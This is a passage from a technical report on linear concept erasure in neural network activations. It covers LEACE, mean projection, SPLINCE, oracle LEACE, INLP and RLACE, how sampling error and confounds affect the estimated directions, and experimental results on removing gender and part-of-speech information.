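2. Deleting its component along (1.31, −0.54) gives (0.38, 0.92).
3. Unwhitening gives (1, 1), in agreement with the rule that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, x₂).

After whitening, the other coordinates contain no linear information about the component that the projection deletes, so orthogonal projection is the best choice. In the original coordinates, this same projection is generally oblique.

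The condition Mδ = 0 specifies what the edit must delete, but not where the edited activations end up. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point in the remaining subspace, but that reason applies only once the subspace has been chosen. In the example, mean projection puts the edited activations on the vertical axis and LEACE puts them on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. The diagonal is closer to the original activations on average, because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together.

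For a concept with two classes, LEACE replaces the component along δ with its best linear prediction from the remaining coordinates. Here the best prediction of x₁ is x₂. Compared with orthogonal projection around the mean, this reduces the mean squared change by the predictable share from the last section, 1 − 1/((dᵀSd)(dᵀS⁻¹d)). With d = (1, 0), that share is 1 − 1/(3 × 0.5), or one third, so the mean squared change falls from 3 to 2. If the other coordinates predict nothing about the component along δ, then δ is an eigenvector of S, and LEACE makes the same change as the orthogonal projection.

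An oblique projection can make an activation longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. For instance, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). When *LEACE* applied the method at every layer of language models, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. The paper solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix, just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture still defeats every linear classifier, because both matrices send δ to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

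### Plain projection as a special case

*MidSteer* proves that projecting out the mean difference is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. With S = I, whitening leaves the activations unchanged, the score s is δ·x, and the LEACE formula becomes x − (d·x)d, where d is δ scaled to length one. The usual steering method for erasure is therefore optimal for such data.

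Rescaling each coordinate separately to variance one leaves the correlations in place, so it does not satisfy the assumption. In the example, it would divide x₁ by √3, and the two coordinates would still have a covariance of 0.58. Plain projection would then set the first coordinate to zero, while LEACE would set it to 0.58x₂.

The assumption about the mean matters less. On whitened data with a nonzero mean m, plain projection sets the component along d to zero, while LEACE sets it to d·m. The two results differ by the same constant vector for every activation, so a retrained adversary can absorb the difference into its bias. The difference may still change a fixed reader's output, which is why Marshall and colleagues project around a reference point.

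*MidSteer* also adds a strength β to both edits, which then subtract β times the usual amount. This multiplies the covariance with the label by 1 − β, so β = 0.5 halves it and β = 2 reverses its sign. *MidSteer* uses β = 2 to swap a concept for its opposite. This reflection is invertible, so a retrained linear classifier can predict the label as well as it could before the edit. Only β = 1 makes the covariance zero and guards the label, so an edit tuned for the greatest effect on a model's behaviour may not hide the concept.

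### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the coordinates, and a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. The example can also be described by u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₂, which lose no information because x₁ = u + v. The mean difference is still (2, 0), but u and v are uncorrelated. Projecting out the mean difference now deletes u and keeps v, which gives (x₂, x₂) in the original coordinates. Plain projection in the new coordinates therefore gives the same result as LEACE. LEACE gives this result in both coordinate systems because the covariance matrix changes along with the coordinates.

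The choice of coordinates also affects how many projections a concept seems to need. Some researchers project out one classifier's direction after another until new classifiers fail, and take the number of rounds as the number of dimensions a network uses for the concept. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) test this count on two independent numbers, a normally distributed one that determines the label and one that is pure noise. One projection removes the concept. They then add a multiple of the noise to the first number, an invertible change that preserves all the information, and prove that the count rises to two.

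Projecting out the classifier's direction (1, −1) fails in the example for the same reason. After the first projection, the activations lie on a line along which the classes still differ. A second round would project out that line too, leaving only zeros. One well-chosen projection prevents any linear classifier from recovering the label and keeps x₂.

Jin and colleagues prove that the count stays the same under such coordinate changes if the projections use a suitable measure of length that changes with the coordinates. The covariance matrix provides one, though they stress that it is not the uniquely right measure for a concept's meaning.

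### Same information, different readers

Mean projection turns the example into (0, x₂), and LEACE turns it into (x₂, x₂). LEACE changes the data less, but both versions contain only x₂, so a retrained adversary learns the same amount from either. If both classes are normally distributed, x₂ has the same distribution in each, and even a nonlinear adversary learns nothing about the class.

A fixed classifier or layer can respond quite differently to the two versions. After mean projection, the old classifier's score x₁ − x₂ becomes −x₂, which still varies from input to input but no longer depends on the concept. After LEACE, the score is always 0. A later layer that uses x₁ + x₂ for some other purpose receives x₂ after mean projection and 2x₂ after LEACE. For a given x₂, the original x₁ + x₂ averaged 2x₂, so LEACE disturbs this layer less.

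Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom to preserve information about a second label. Removing gender from biographies, for example, may also remove information about professions, because the two are correlated. Their method, SPLINCE, prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. It makes the smallest change to the activations that meets both conditions.

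For a concept with two classes, SPLINCE also moves each activation along δ, but the score that determines the distance must be uncorrelated with the task label. Suppose the covariance of (x₁, x₂) with the task label in the example is (0.4, 0.2). Mean projection reduces it to (0, 0.2) and LEACE to (0.2, 0.2). SPLINCE replaces x₁ with 2x₂, which keeps the covariance at (0.4, 0.2). Its mean squared change is 3, compared with 2 for LEACE.

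The mean squared change rises steeply when the concept and the task lie along nearly the same direction. If the task covariance were (0.4, 0.02), SPLINCE would have to replace x₁ with 20x₂, and the mean squared change would be 363. If it were (0.4, 0), no edit could satisfy both conditions, because Mδ = 0 would also delete the task's covariance.

SPLINCE does not help a linear task classifier that is retrained without regularisation. The three versions (0, x₂), (x₂, x₂) and (2x₂, x₂) contain the same information, so a linear classifier can compute the same scores from each. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that projections deleting the same subspace lead to the same predictions after unregularised retraining. The choice among such projections matters in two situations.

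One situation is *regularised* training, which adds a penalty for large weights. To produce the score x₂, a classifier needs weights with a squared length of at least 1 on (0, x₂), 1/2 on (x₂, x₂) and 1/5 on (2x₂, x₂), the SPLINCE version. The penalty therefore suppresses the task signal least in the SPLINCE version. The other situation is a frozen linear reader, which is not retrained after the edit. Because SPLINCE preserves the task covariance, the reader's output keeps its covariance with the task label. Its accuracy can still change, because the edit also changes the spread of its outputs.

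Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on biographies from Bias in Bios, toxicity data, photographs of faces, and Winobias, which tests whether models link pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. SPLINCE did better than earlier methods on benchmarks such as Bias in Bios and Winobias, removing the protected attribute with little harm to the main task. These gains do not show that SPLINCE leaves more task information in the activations than LEACE does. By the theorem about retraining, regularisation is the only reason a refitted linear classifier can do better on its training data with SPLINCE than with LEACE. The case for SPLINCE is strongest when the model is frozen, although the researchers report failures when they edited several layers.

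### Subtraction that uses the label

LEACE computes its edit from the activation alone. If the label of every input is known, label-dependent subtraction can reach equal means with a smaller change. The optimal version is the edit that EleutherAI derives by regressing the activations on the label, called *oracle LEACE*. For two classes it is

x′ = x − (z − p)δ.

Activations with the concept move by −(1 − p)δ and the others by +pδ.

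No edit smaller than oracle LEACE's, linear or nonlinear, can bring the covariance with the label to zero. In each coordinate, only the regression on the label correlates with the label. Any edit that brings the covariance to zero must remove that part, and oracle LEACE removes nothing else.

Oracle LEACE's mean squared change is p(1 − p)|δ|², which is 1 in the example, half that of LEACE. In general, oracle LEACE's change divided by LEACE's equals the share of the label's variance that a least-squares regression on the activations can explain. The better the activations predict the label, the smaller oracle LEACE's advantage.

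In the example, oracle LEACE leaves exactly the within-class covariance, (2, 1; 1, 1). If the classes are normally distributed, their distributions become identical and no adversary of any kind can tell them apart.

With other distributions the edit can backfire, because the edited activation depends on the label as well as on the original activation. Suppose an activation is a single number, 0 or 1. In class A it is 1 with probability 0.4, and in class B with probability 0.7. The best guess from the original number is right 65 percent of the time. The means differ by 0.3, so oracle LEACE adds 0.15 in class A and subtracts 0.15 in class B. Both means are now 0.55, but the values are

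- 0.15 and 1.15 in class A,
- −0.15 and 0.85 in class B.

Each of the four values occurs in only one class, so a lookup table recovers the label every time. Logistic regression still does no better than a constant prediction. But even a single threshold that predicts "A" for numbers above 1 is right 70 percent of the time, which is more than any classifier could achieve before the edit.

In experiments that EleutherAI describes as preliminary, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited in this way were also often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data. It suggests oracle LEACE mainly for the activations of frozen models, whose later layers cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

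LEACE computes the edited activation from the original activation alone, so the edited one cannot contain more information about the label than the original. When the activations are the numbers 0 and 1, there is only one dimension to delete, and LEACE turns every activation into 0.55. In higher dimensions, it leaves the other coordinates in place, along with any nonlinear information about the concept that they already contained.

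## What happens when the direction is estimated from noisy data

The proofs so far assumed that the means and covariances were known. In practice, they are estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled activations, and four things can go wrong. The estimated direction can differ from the true one. Subtraction can remove the wrong amount. Wrong labels can make the data describe a slightly different concept. Edits that need a covariance matrix, such as LEACE, can rely on a poor estimate of it when samples are too few. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

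### A wrong angle and a wrong amount

Let u be the true direction and e the estimated direction, both unit vectors, separated by an angle t. The concept part of an activation is cu, where the component c varies across inputs with mean m and variance v. The concept part's *energy* is its average squared length, m² + v.

Projection along e leaves c(u − cos t · e) of the concept part. The vector in brackets has length sin t, so the average energy left is

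sin²(t)(m² + v).

Subtracting the mean amount m along e leaves cu − me, whose squared length is c² − 2cm cos t + m². On average this is

v + 2m²(1 − cos t).

If the amount of the concept has mean m = 5 and variance v = 4, and the estimated direction is off by t = 22 degrees, the energy starts at 29. Projection leaves about 4.1 and subtraction about 7.6. Most of the gap comes from v, which a fixed subtraction can't reduce at any angle. If v is zero, every input has the same amount of the concept, and projection leaves 3.5 while subtraction leaves 3.6. Subtraction always leaves v cos²(t) + m²(1 − cos t)² more than projection, and this difference is never negative, so projection never does worse by this measure.

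Projection also calculates how much to remove from each activation, while subtraction requires someone to choose the amount. Subtracting an amount a leaves energy of v + (a − m)² + 2am(1 − cos t). Small errors in a have little effect. Choosing a = 4 instead of 5 raises the remaining energy from 7.6 to 7.9, but choosing a = 10 raises it to 36, which is more than the energy before subtraction.

This measure covers only the concept, but projection also removes unrelated content, because it deletes everything along e. Suppose e tilts away from u towards a direction w, along which an unrelated feature varies with mean zero and variance 100. Projection along e deletes 14 percent of that feature's energy. It also moves part of the feature onto the true concept direction, where it adds a variance of about 12, three times the concept's own. A fixed layer that uses the component along u then receives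 mostly noise from the other feature. Fixed subtraction leaves the unrelated variation unchanged.

### How far off a sampled mean difference is

Suppose a researcher has n independent examples per class, and the activations have d independent coordinates, each with variance one within a class. An average of n examples has variance 1/n in each coordinate, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2/n. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared error of 2d/n. In a space of many dimensions, a random error is almost entirely at right angles to any given direction. The true difference δ and the error are therefore two sides of a right triangle, and

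tan t ≈ √(2d/n) / |δ|.

With 4,096 coordinates, 500 examples per class and a true difference of length 10, the error in the estimated difference has a squared length of 16.4 and a length of 4.05, which puts the estimate about 22 degrees from the true direction. Halving the tangent of this angle takes four times as many examples, and reaching 5 degrees would take about 10,700 per class. The estimated difference is also too long, about 10.8 instead of 10, so a subtraction based on it also subtracts the wrong amount.

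Projecting out this estimate leaves a true class difference of 10 sin t, or about 3.75. If the classes are normally distributed and equally large, a linear classifier aligned with the remaining difference is right 97 percent of the time. A real adversary would do worse because they must estimate that difference from their own data.

Real activations are anisotropic, meaning their variance differs between directions, often enormously. To get the expected squared error of the estimate, divide each class's total variance by its number of examples and add the two results. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the version in which the concept examples stay fixed and only the N comparison examples are random. In that case, the total variance of the estimate is the total variance of the comparison data divided by N. Two datasets with the same number of coordinates can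 therefore need very different numbers of examples to reach the same expected error.

The error also tends to be largest in the directions where the data vary most. Suppose the total variance is still 4,096, but a single direction at right angles to δ holds half of it. The length of the error stays about the same, but half of its expected squared length now lies along that direction. With an error of typical size, the angle between the estimate and δ is 22 degrees, as in the isotropic case, but projecting out the estimate removes a variance of about 144 from the activations instead of 1.

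Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly such estimates converge in Llama 2 7B Chat as the number of example pairs grows. Each of the 36 datasets covered one behaviour or personality trait. Each pair combined one prompt with two opposite answers, so much of the prompt's contribution cancelled out. Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, ranging from 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the subset's vector and the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

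These cosines overstate the accuracy because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the errors of different pairs are independent and spread over many dimensions, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference at 150 pairs implies a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction, which is again an angle of 22 degrees. The reference itself would be about 12 degrees from the true direction.

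A stable estimate can still be a poor description of the behaviour. Braun ranked the datasets by how well their vectors steered the model on 500 further prompts. The individual differences pointed in similar directions in the six best datasets but were scattered in the six worst, some at right angles to the average. Higher agreement predicted larger effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Such behaviours may have no single true direction for the estimate to approach, and collecting more pairs of one type would only make the estimate for that type more precise.

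### Wrong labels and the worst case

If 10 percent of the labels in each of two equally large classes are wrong at random, the expected mean difference shrinks to 80 percent of its length but keeps its direction. In the example above, the difference now has length 8 while the error still has length 4.05, so the angle grows from 22 to 27 degrees. Label-dependent subtraction is affected more because it uses the labels twice, to estimate the difference and to decide which way to move each activation. It therefore closes only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the true gap.

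Systematic errors do change the estimated direction. If annotators mark popular misconceptions as true, the mean difference tilts from "true" towards "widely believed", and more data won't correct it. EleutherAI's argument for the mean difference addresses this case. The argument assumes that the network's unobserved readout is a linear score β·x + α. This score only has to predict the given labels better than the best constant does, so the labels can be noisy or describe a merely related concept. The loss must be convex, and it must never increase with the score when the label is 1 or decrease with it when the label is 0. The usual classification losses meet these conditions.

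So β·δ is positive, where δ is the mean difference under the given labels. If it were not, the average score of the examples labelled 1 would be no higher than that of the examples labelled 0. As in the proof about equal means, replacing every score by the average of its labelled class doesn't raise the loss. Now replace both averages by the overall average. The scores of the examples labelled 1 rise or stay the same, and the other scores fall or stay the same, so again the loss doesn't rise. But the score is now a constant, so the original score was no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption that it was better.

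EleutherAI also proves the converse, that any β with a positive β·δ beats a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. The labels therefore rule out only half of all weight vectors. A step along a unit vector s changes the score in proportion to β·s. Only the s that points along δ gives this change the right sign for every remaining β. In the last section's dataset, δ was (2, 0) and the best classifier's weights were proportional to (1, −1). The network's own weights might be proportional to (1, 2), since their dot product with δ is positive. A step along (1, −1) would then lower the network's score, while a step along (1, 0) would raise it.

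The guarantee covers the sign of the effect, but the effect can be arbitrarily small. It also holds only for the exact mean difference of the labelled population. If the estimate is 22 degrees off, some possible scores move the wrong way. Finally, the guarantee covers only additive steps, so the reason to prefer the mean difference for projection comes instead from the theorem about equal class means.

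### When the examples share more than the concept

The mean difference includes every feature that correlates with the label in the examples. Suppose 95 percent of the singular subjects in a dataset appear in simple sentences and 95 percent of the plural subjects appear in complex ones. The mean difference is then the difference due to number plus 0.9 times the difference due to sentence type. If the sentence-type difference is five times as long as the number difference and at right angles to it, the estimate is 77 degrees away from the number direction, and adding more examples with the same correlation does not reduce that angle.

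Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, training probes on 600 sentences with this imbalance and testing them on sentences with the same imbalance, with none, and with the reverse. In a second task, the probes classified prompts as harmful or harmless. Most harmless training prompts were direct requests, while most harmful ones used role-play or other disguises. Their method, CARE, uses the known sentence type or prompt style, which they call the *environment*. It fits one direction shared by all environments, plus a correction for each environment that is perpendicular to the shared direction. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three kinds of probe.

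| Task and model | Direction | Same imbalance | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Mean difference | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| | CARE, shared direction only | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B | Mean difference | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| | CARE, shared direction only | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

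In the number task, the mean difference was in effect detecting sentence type. CARE's shared direction performed much better here and also transferred to new data. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that Karlekar and colleagues had not used in training, it classified 79.7 percent correctly, compared with 65.2 percent for the mean difference. But in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy fell to 44.5 percent under the reversed imbalance, which is worse than guessing.

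Whether a confounded direction counts as an error depends on the purpose of the edit. An adversary who retrains on data with the same imbalance can use sentence type to predict the label, so linear guardedness requires deleting the whole mean difference, including the confound. Projecting out only CARE's shared direction would generally leave sentence type in place, and sentence type predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time. Someone who wants to know how a model uses grammatical number needs the cleaner direction, because ablating a confounded one can fail to remove the concept.

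CARE requires knowing each example's environment. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tried whitening the activations before fitting the probe, which doesn't require that information. Whitening removes regularised training's preference for high-variance features, which often include confounds. This preference arises because a feature with ten times the spread needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same score.

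Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background, water or land, matches the type of bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points, averaged over ten runs. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the confound. They suggest that negation is not a high-variance feature and may even be needed for the task. Whitening therefore helps against some confounds, but a researcher who doesn't know the confound can't tell in advance whether whitening will help.

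### A covariance matrix from too few samples

Whitening magnifies the directions with the smallest estimated variance, which are the ones estimated least accurately from samples. Physicists face the same problem when they fit simulations of particle decays. *D-meson semileptonic decays to pseudoscalars from four-flavor lattice QCD* (2022) explains that the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are more spread out than the true ones, and that the small ones are poorly determined.

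The effect is large even with thousands of examples. Suppose the data has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance one, and we have 8,192 examples. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Whitening with this matrix stretches some directions 3.4-fold and shrinks others to 0.6 of their length, when it should leave them all unchanged. With only 1,000 examples, the matrix has rank 999 at most, so at least 3,097 directions appear to have no variance.

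*Shrinkage* pulls the sample eigenvalues back together. The linear version takes a weighted average of the sample covariance matrix and a multiple of the identity matrix. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) derives the widely used Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which has this form, by treating the identity-like part as prior knowledge about the covariance. In the example, giving the identity a weight of 0.2 narrows the eigenvalue range to 0.27 to 2.5 and reduces the greatest stretch from 3.4 to 1.9. The nonlinear version, which Holstege and colleagues used, keeps the sample eigenvectors and corrects each eigenvalue separately.

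In simulations with 1,000 training examples, whitening with the sample covariance matrix worked poorly when there were also about 1,000 noise coordinates. The matrix was nearly singular, so whitening magnified noise that the classifier then relied on. On the real benchmarks, results with shrinkage did not differ significantly from results with the sample covariance matrix.

With a two-class concept, LEACE guards the fitting data even if the covariance matrix is badly estimated, as long as it is invertible. The matrix only determines how far each activation moves along the estimated mean difference, and any invertible matrix in the formula sends that difference to zero. A bad estimate does make the edit larger than necessary, because new activations move by amounts that depend partly on noise. Shrinking the covariance matrix all the way to a multiple of the identity turns LEACE into orthogonal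 projection around the mean.

### Why guardedness can fail on new data

LEACE deletes the mean difference of the data used to fit it. In new data from the same source, the true difference points in a slightly different direction, and part of it survives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates how much. Take N fitting examples in total, of which a share p have the concept. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the surviving difference is about

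(d − 1) / (Np(1 − p)),

provided the concept is strong compared with the sampling error. The strength of the concept doesn't appear in the formula. A stronger concept gives a more accurate angle, but there is also more of it to leave behind, and the two effects cancel. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples per class, the formula gives 16.4, or a length of 4.05. The 3.75 calculated earlier approaches this value as the true difference grows.

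Because the formula applies in whitened coordinates, every dimension counts fully, even if the data vary little along it. A very uneven covariance gives no protection, because an adversary can rescale the low-variance directions.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also measured the effect on CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The experiment covered 85 pairs of attributes and four image models with 768-dimensional activations. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 after erasure, as the theory requires. On photographs of new people, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model.

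The formula predicts leaks of about this size. Each fit used roughly 93,000 images. A score aligned with the surviving difference would reach an AUROC of 0.55 for an attribute that half of the images have, and 0.58 for one that a tenth of them have. These are rough upper limits, since an attacker also has to estimate the surviving difference.

Rare attributes leak much more. The same paper tested a variant of LEACE on chest X-rays, with the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. This variant equalises the class means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube, again in 768 dimensions. On new patients in this group, a logistic-regression attacker reached an AUROC of 0.651 using activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. When an exploratory follow-up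 fitted the edit on the same activations that were to be released, the AUROC fell to 0.502, so sampling error had caused nearly all of the linear leak. An organisation can refit the edit this way before publishing a fixed dataset, but a deployed model keeps receiving new inputs that could not have been included in the fit.

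## Tests on stored representations with linear probes

LEACE prevents any linear probe trained with a convex loss from recovering the removed concept on the data used to fit the edit, so an informative test needs other data. Researchers run labelled inputs through a network once, save the activations, and split them into training and test sets. They fit the edit on the training set and apply it to both. Then they train a new linear probe for the removed concept on the edited training activations and score it on the edited test activations. To check what else the edit removed, they count the dimensions lost, measure how far the activations moved, or train a second classifier for information that should remain, such as a person's profession.

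The probe must be trained after the removal, because an existing classifier can fail even when the information remains. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from short biographies while a built-in adversary was trained to predict gender (*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, 2022). By the end of training the adversary did little better than chance, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender with more than 99 percent accuracy.

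A probe can show that information is available in the activations without showing that the network uses it. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well probes could extract a property from BERT's activations and how important that property was to BERT's word predictions.

### Gender in word embeddings

The earliest evaluations measured bias without training a new probe. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its component along the gender direction. They then deleted that component from neutral words, so the measure is zero for those words by construction. They knew the measure missed what they called indirect bias. On the line from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" was one of the five occupations closest to the "softball" end, and they attributed 67 percent of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the edit, "receptionist" dropped out of the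 top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias remained. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. Projection hardly changes the similarity between most pairs of words, so "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it remained near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbors fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

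They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the edited vectors, and it identified the original bias of 4,000 other words with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent. That classifier was nonlinear, so the result doesn't show whether a linear probe would also succeed. Ravfogel and colleagues ran the linear test in *Null It Out* on GloVe, another set of word vectors. After they projected out the differences within ten gendered word pairs, a linear classifier was still right 80.7 percent of the time. In the 2022 experiments, projecting out up to ten principal components of the same differences had almost no effect on a linear classifier's accuracy. Ten components span nearly the same space as the ten differences, so the two results are hard to reconcile, but in both cases a linear classifier could still identify gender easily.

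In the GloVe experiments, a word was labelled male-biased if it lay far towards "he" on the axis between "he" and "she". Removing the ten differences deletes that axis completely, including the coordinate that defined the labels. The probe still succeeded because the remaining coordinates were correlated with the deleted one.

*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) includes a baseline that subtracts the same gender vector from every word. It calls projecting every word "a better baseline", and reports that this projection alone reduced bias more than Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure, which also adjusts selected word pairs. A new linear probe is as accurate after the subtraction as before, but scores on common bias tests for word embeddings could still change, because these tests compare the angles between vectors measured from the origin, and a shift alters those angles. A fixed subtraction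 can therefore improve a bias score without removing any information. None of the other experiments described below includes a subtraction baseline.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* presents *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vector, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class. With more than two classes, each round removes up to one direction per class. INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weight vector usually isn't parallel to the difference between the class means, so each projection leaves part of that difference.

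For the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words, and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds of projection and to 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead left it at 80.7 percent. But many professions still had biased neighbors after the projection. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

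They also applied INLP to 393,423 biographies of people in 28 professions to test whether a profession classifier treats men and women alike. For each profession, they compared the share of women it identified correctly with the share of men. The root mean square of these differences over all professions is the *true-positive-rate gap*. With BERT activations, INLP cut the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. INLP used 300 gender classifiers, each trained on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession, so that the edit would also remove gender within professions.

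### Removing one direction instead of many

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduced RLACE and showed that deleting one dimension was enough to erase gender, although the number of rounds had made gender appear to occupy dozens. RLACE treats erasure as a game in which a linear predictor minimises its loss on the concept while an opponent chooses the projection that maximises this loss. The user chooses in advance how many dimensions to delete. With squared error, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the direction of the covariance between the activations and the label. For two classes, this direction is parallel to the difference between the class means.

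Logistic regression has no such formula. The search is also difficult because the average of two projection matrices is not a projection matrix, so RLACE allows such averages during the search. It alternates small steps for the two players and ends with a matrix close to a projection.

On GloVe, RLACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50 percent by deleting one dimension, while INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. The next table gives the results for biographies, using BERT activations compressed to 300 dimensions. The researchers retrained the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5 percent of the time.

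| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 0.102 |

With 100 directions deleted, INLP lost 7.2 points of profession accuracy and RLACE lost 1.9, so the number of deleted directions doesn't fully explain INLP's loss. INLP's later rounds remove whatever still predicts gender, and in these biographies that probably includes information about professions.

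Mean projection reaches the same goal without a search. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared it with INLP on the GloVe vectors. A single mean projection lowered the accuracy of distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words to 50.6 percent, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. The single projection also disturbed other words much less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbors of 40 random words (three for each word), while the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

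INLP raised the correlation on SimLex-999, a test of how well similarities between word vectors agree with human judgments, from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 for mean projection. The improvement was mostly a side effect of deleting dimensions, rather than a result of removing subtler traces of gender that people ignore when they judge similarity. Most of the increase came after the eighth round, when little linear gender information was left. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections scored 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections with no gender step scored 0.447.

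### LEACE on biographies and parts of speech

*LEACE* repeated the biography experiment with BERT's last layer. Of the methods compared, only LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance accuracy at predicting gender with a small change to the representations. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long to compute.

LEACE reduced profession accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent and the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Before the edit, the classifier favoured women in professions with many women and men in professions with few. The correlation between a profession's share of women and its gap fell from 0.867 to 0.392 after the edit.

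Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent, but the gap grew again to 0.158. Most of the gain in fairness therefore disappeared, although linear probes still could not recover gender. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations of women and men overall, while the gap is measured within each profession, where the averages can still differ.

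The second experiment removed part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. After each edit, the rest of the network ran as usual and predicted words. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, nearly half of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The two methods also gave different results for where the information matters. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, even though probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. INLP's result is hard to interpret because it removed so many dimensions.

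Because LEACE makes small edits, researchers could also apply it to every layer in turn, which *LEACE* calls *concept scrubbing*. The paper compared LEACE with Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), which deletes the same subspace by orthogonal projection, without LEACE's adjustment for correlations or its constant term. A new linear probe would fail after either edit, but SAL disrupted the models' own layers, which were not retrained, much more. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

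Even LEACE seems to have removed more than part-of-speech information. In three of the four Pythia models tested, the loss after LEACE was higher than the 2.66 bits from predicting each token by its overall frequency. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that. The later layers were probably also receiving activations unlike any that occurred in training.

### The 2025 comparison

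By 2025, researchers had good reasons to avoid INLP but still used it widely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues with all three methods. It removed information about grammatical relations (41 classes), fine-grained parts of speech (45) and coarse parts of speech (12). The table shows the results for parts of speech when the input included the words BERT had to predict. Cosine similarity compares each activation's direction before and after the edit, and a value of 1 means no change.

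| Tags and measure | No edit | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine: probe accuracy (%), majority 13.2 | 90.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Fine: directions removed | 0 | 765 | 45 | 45 |
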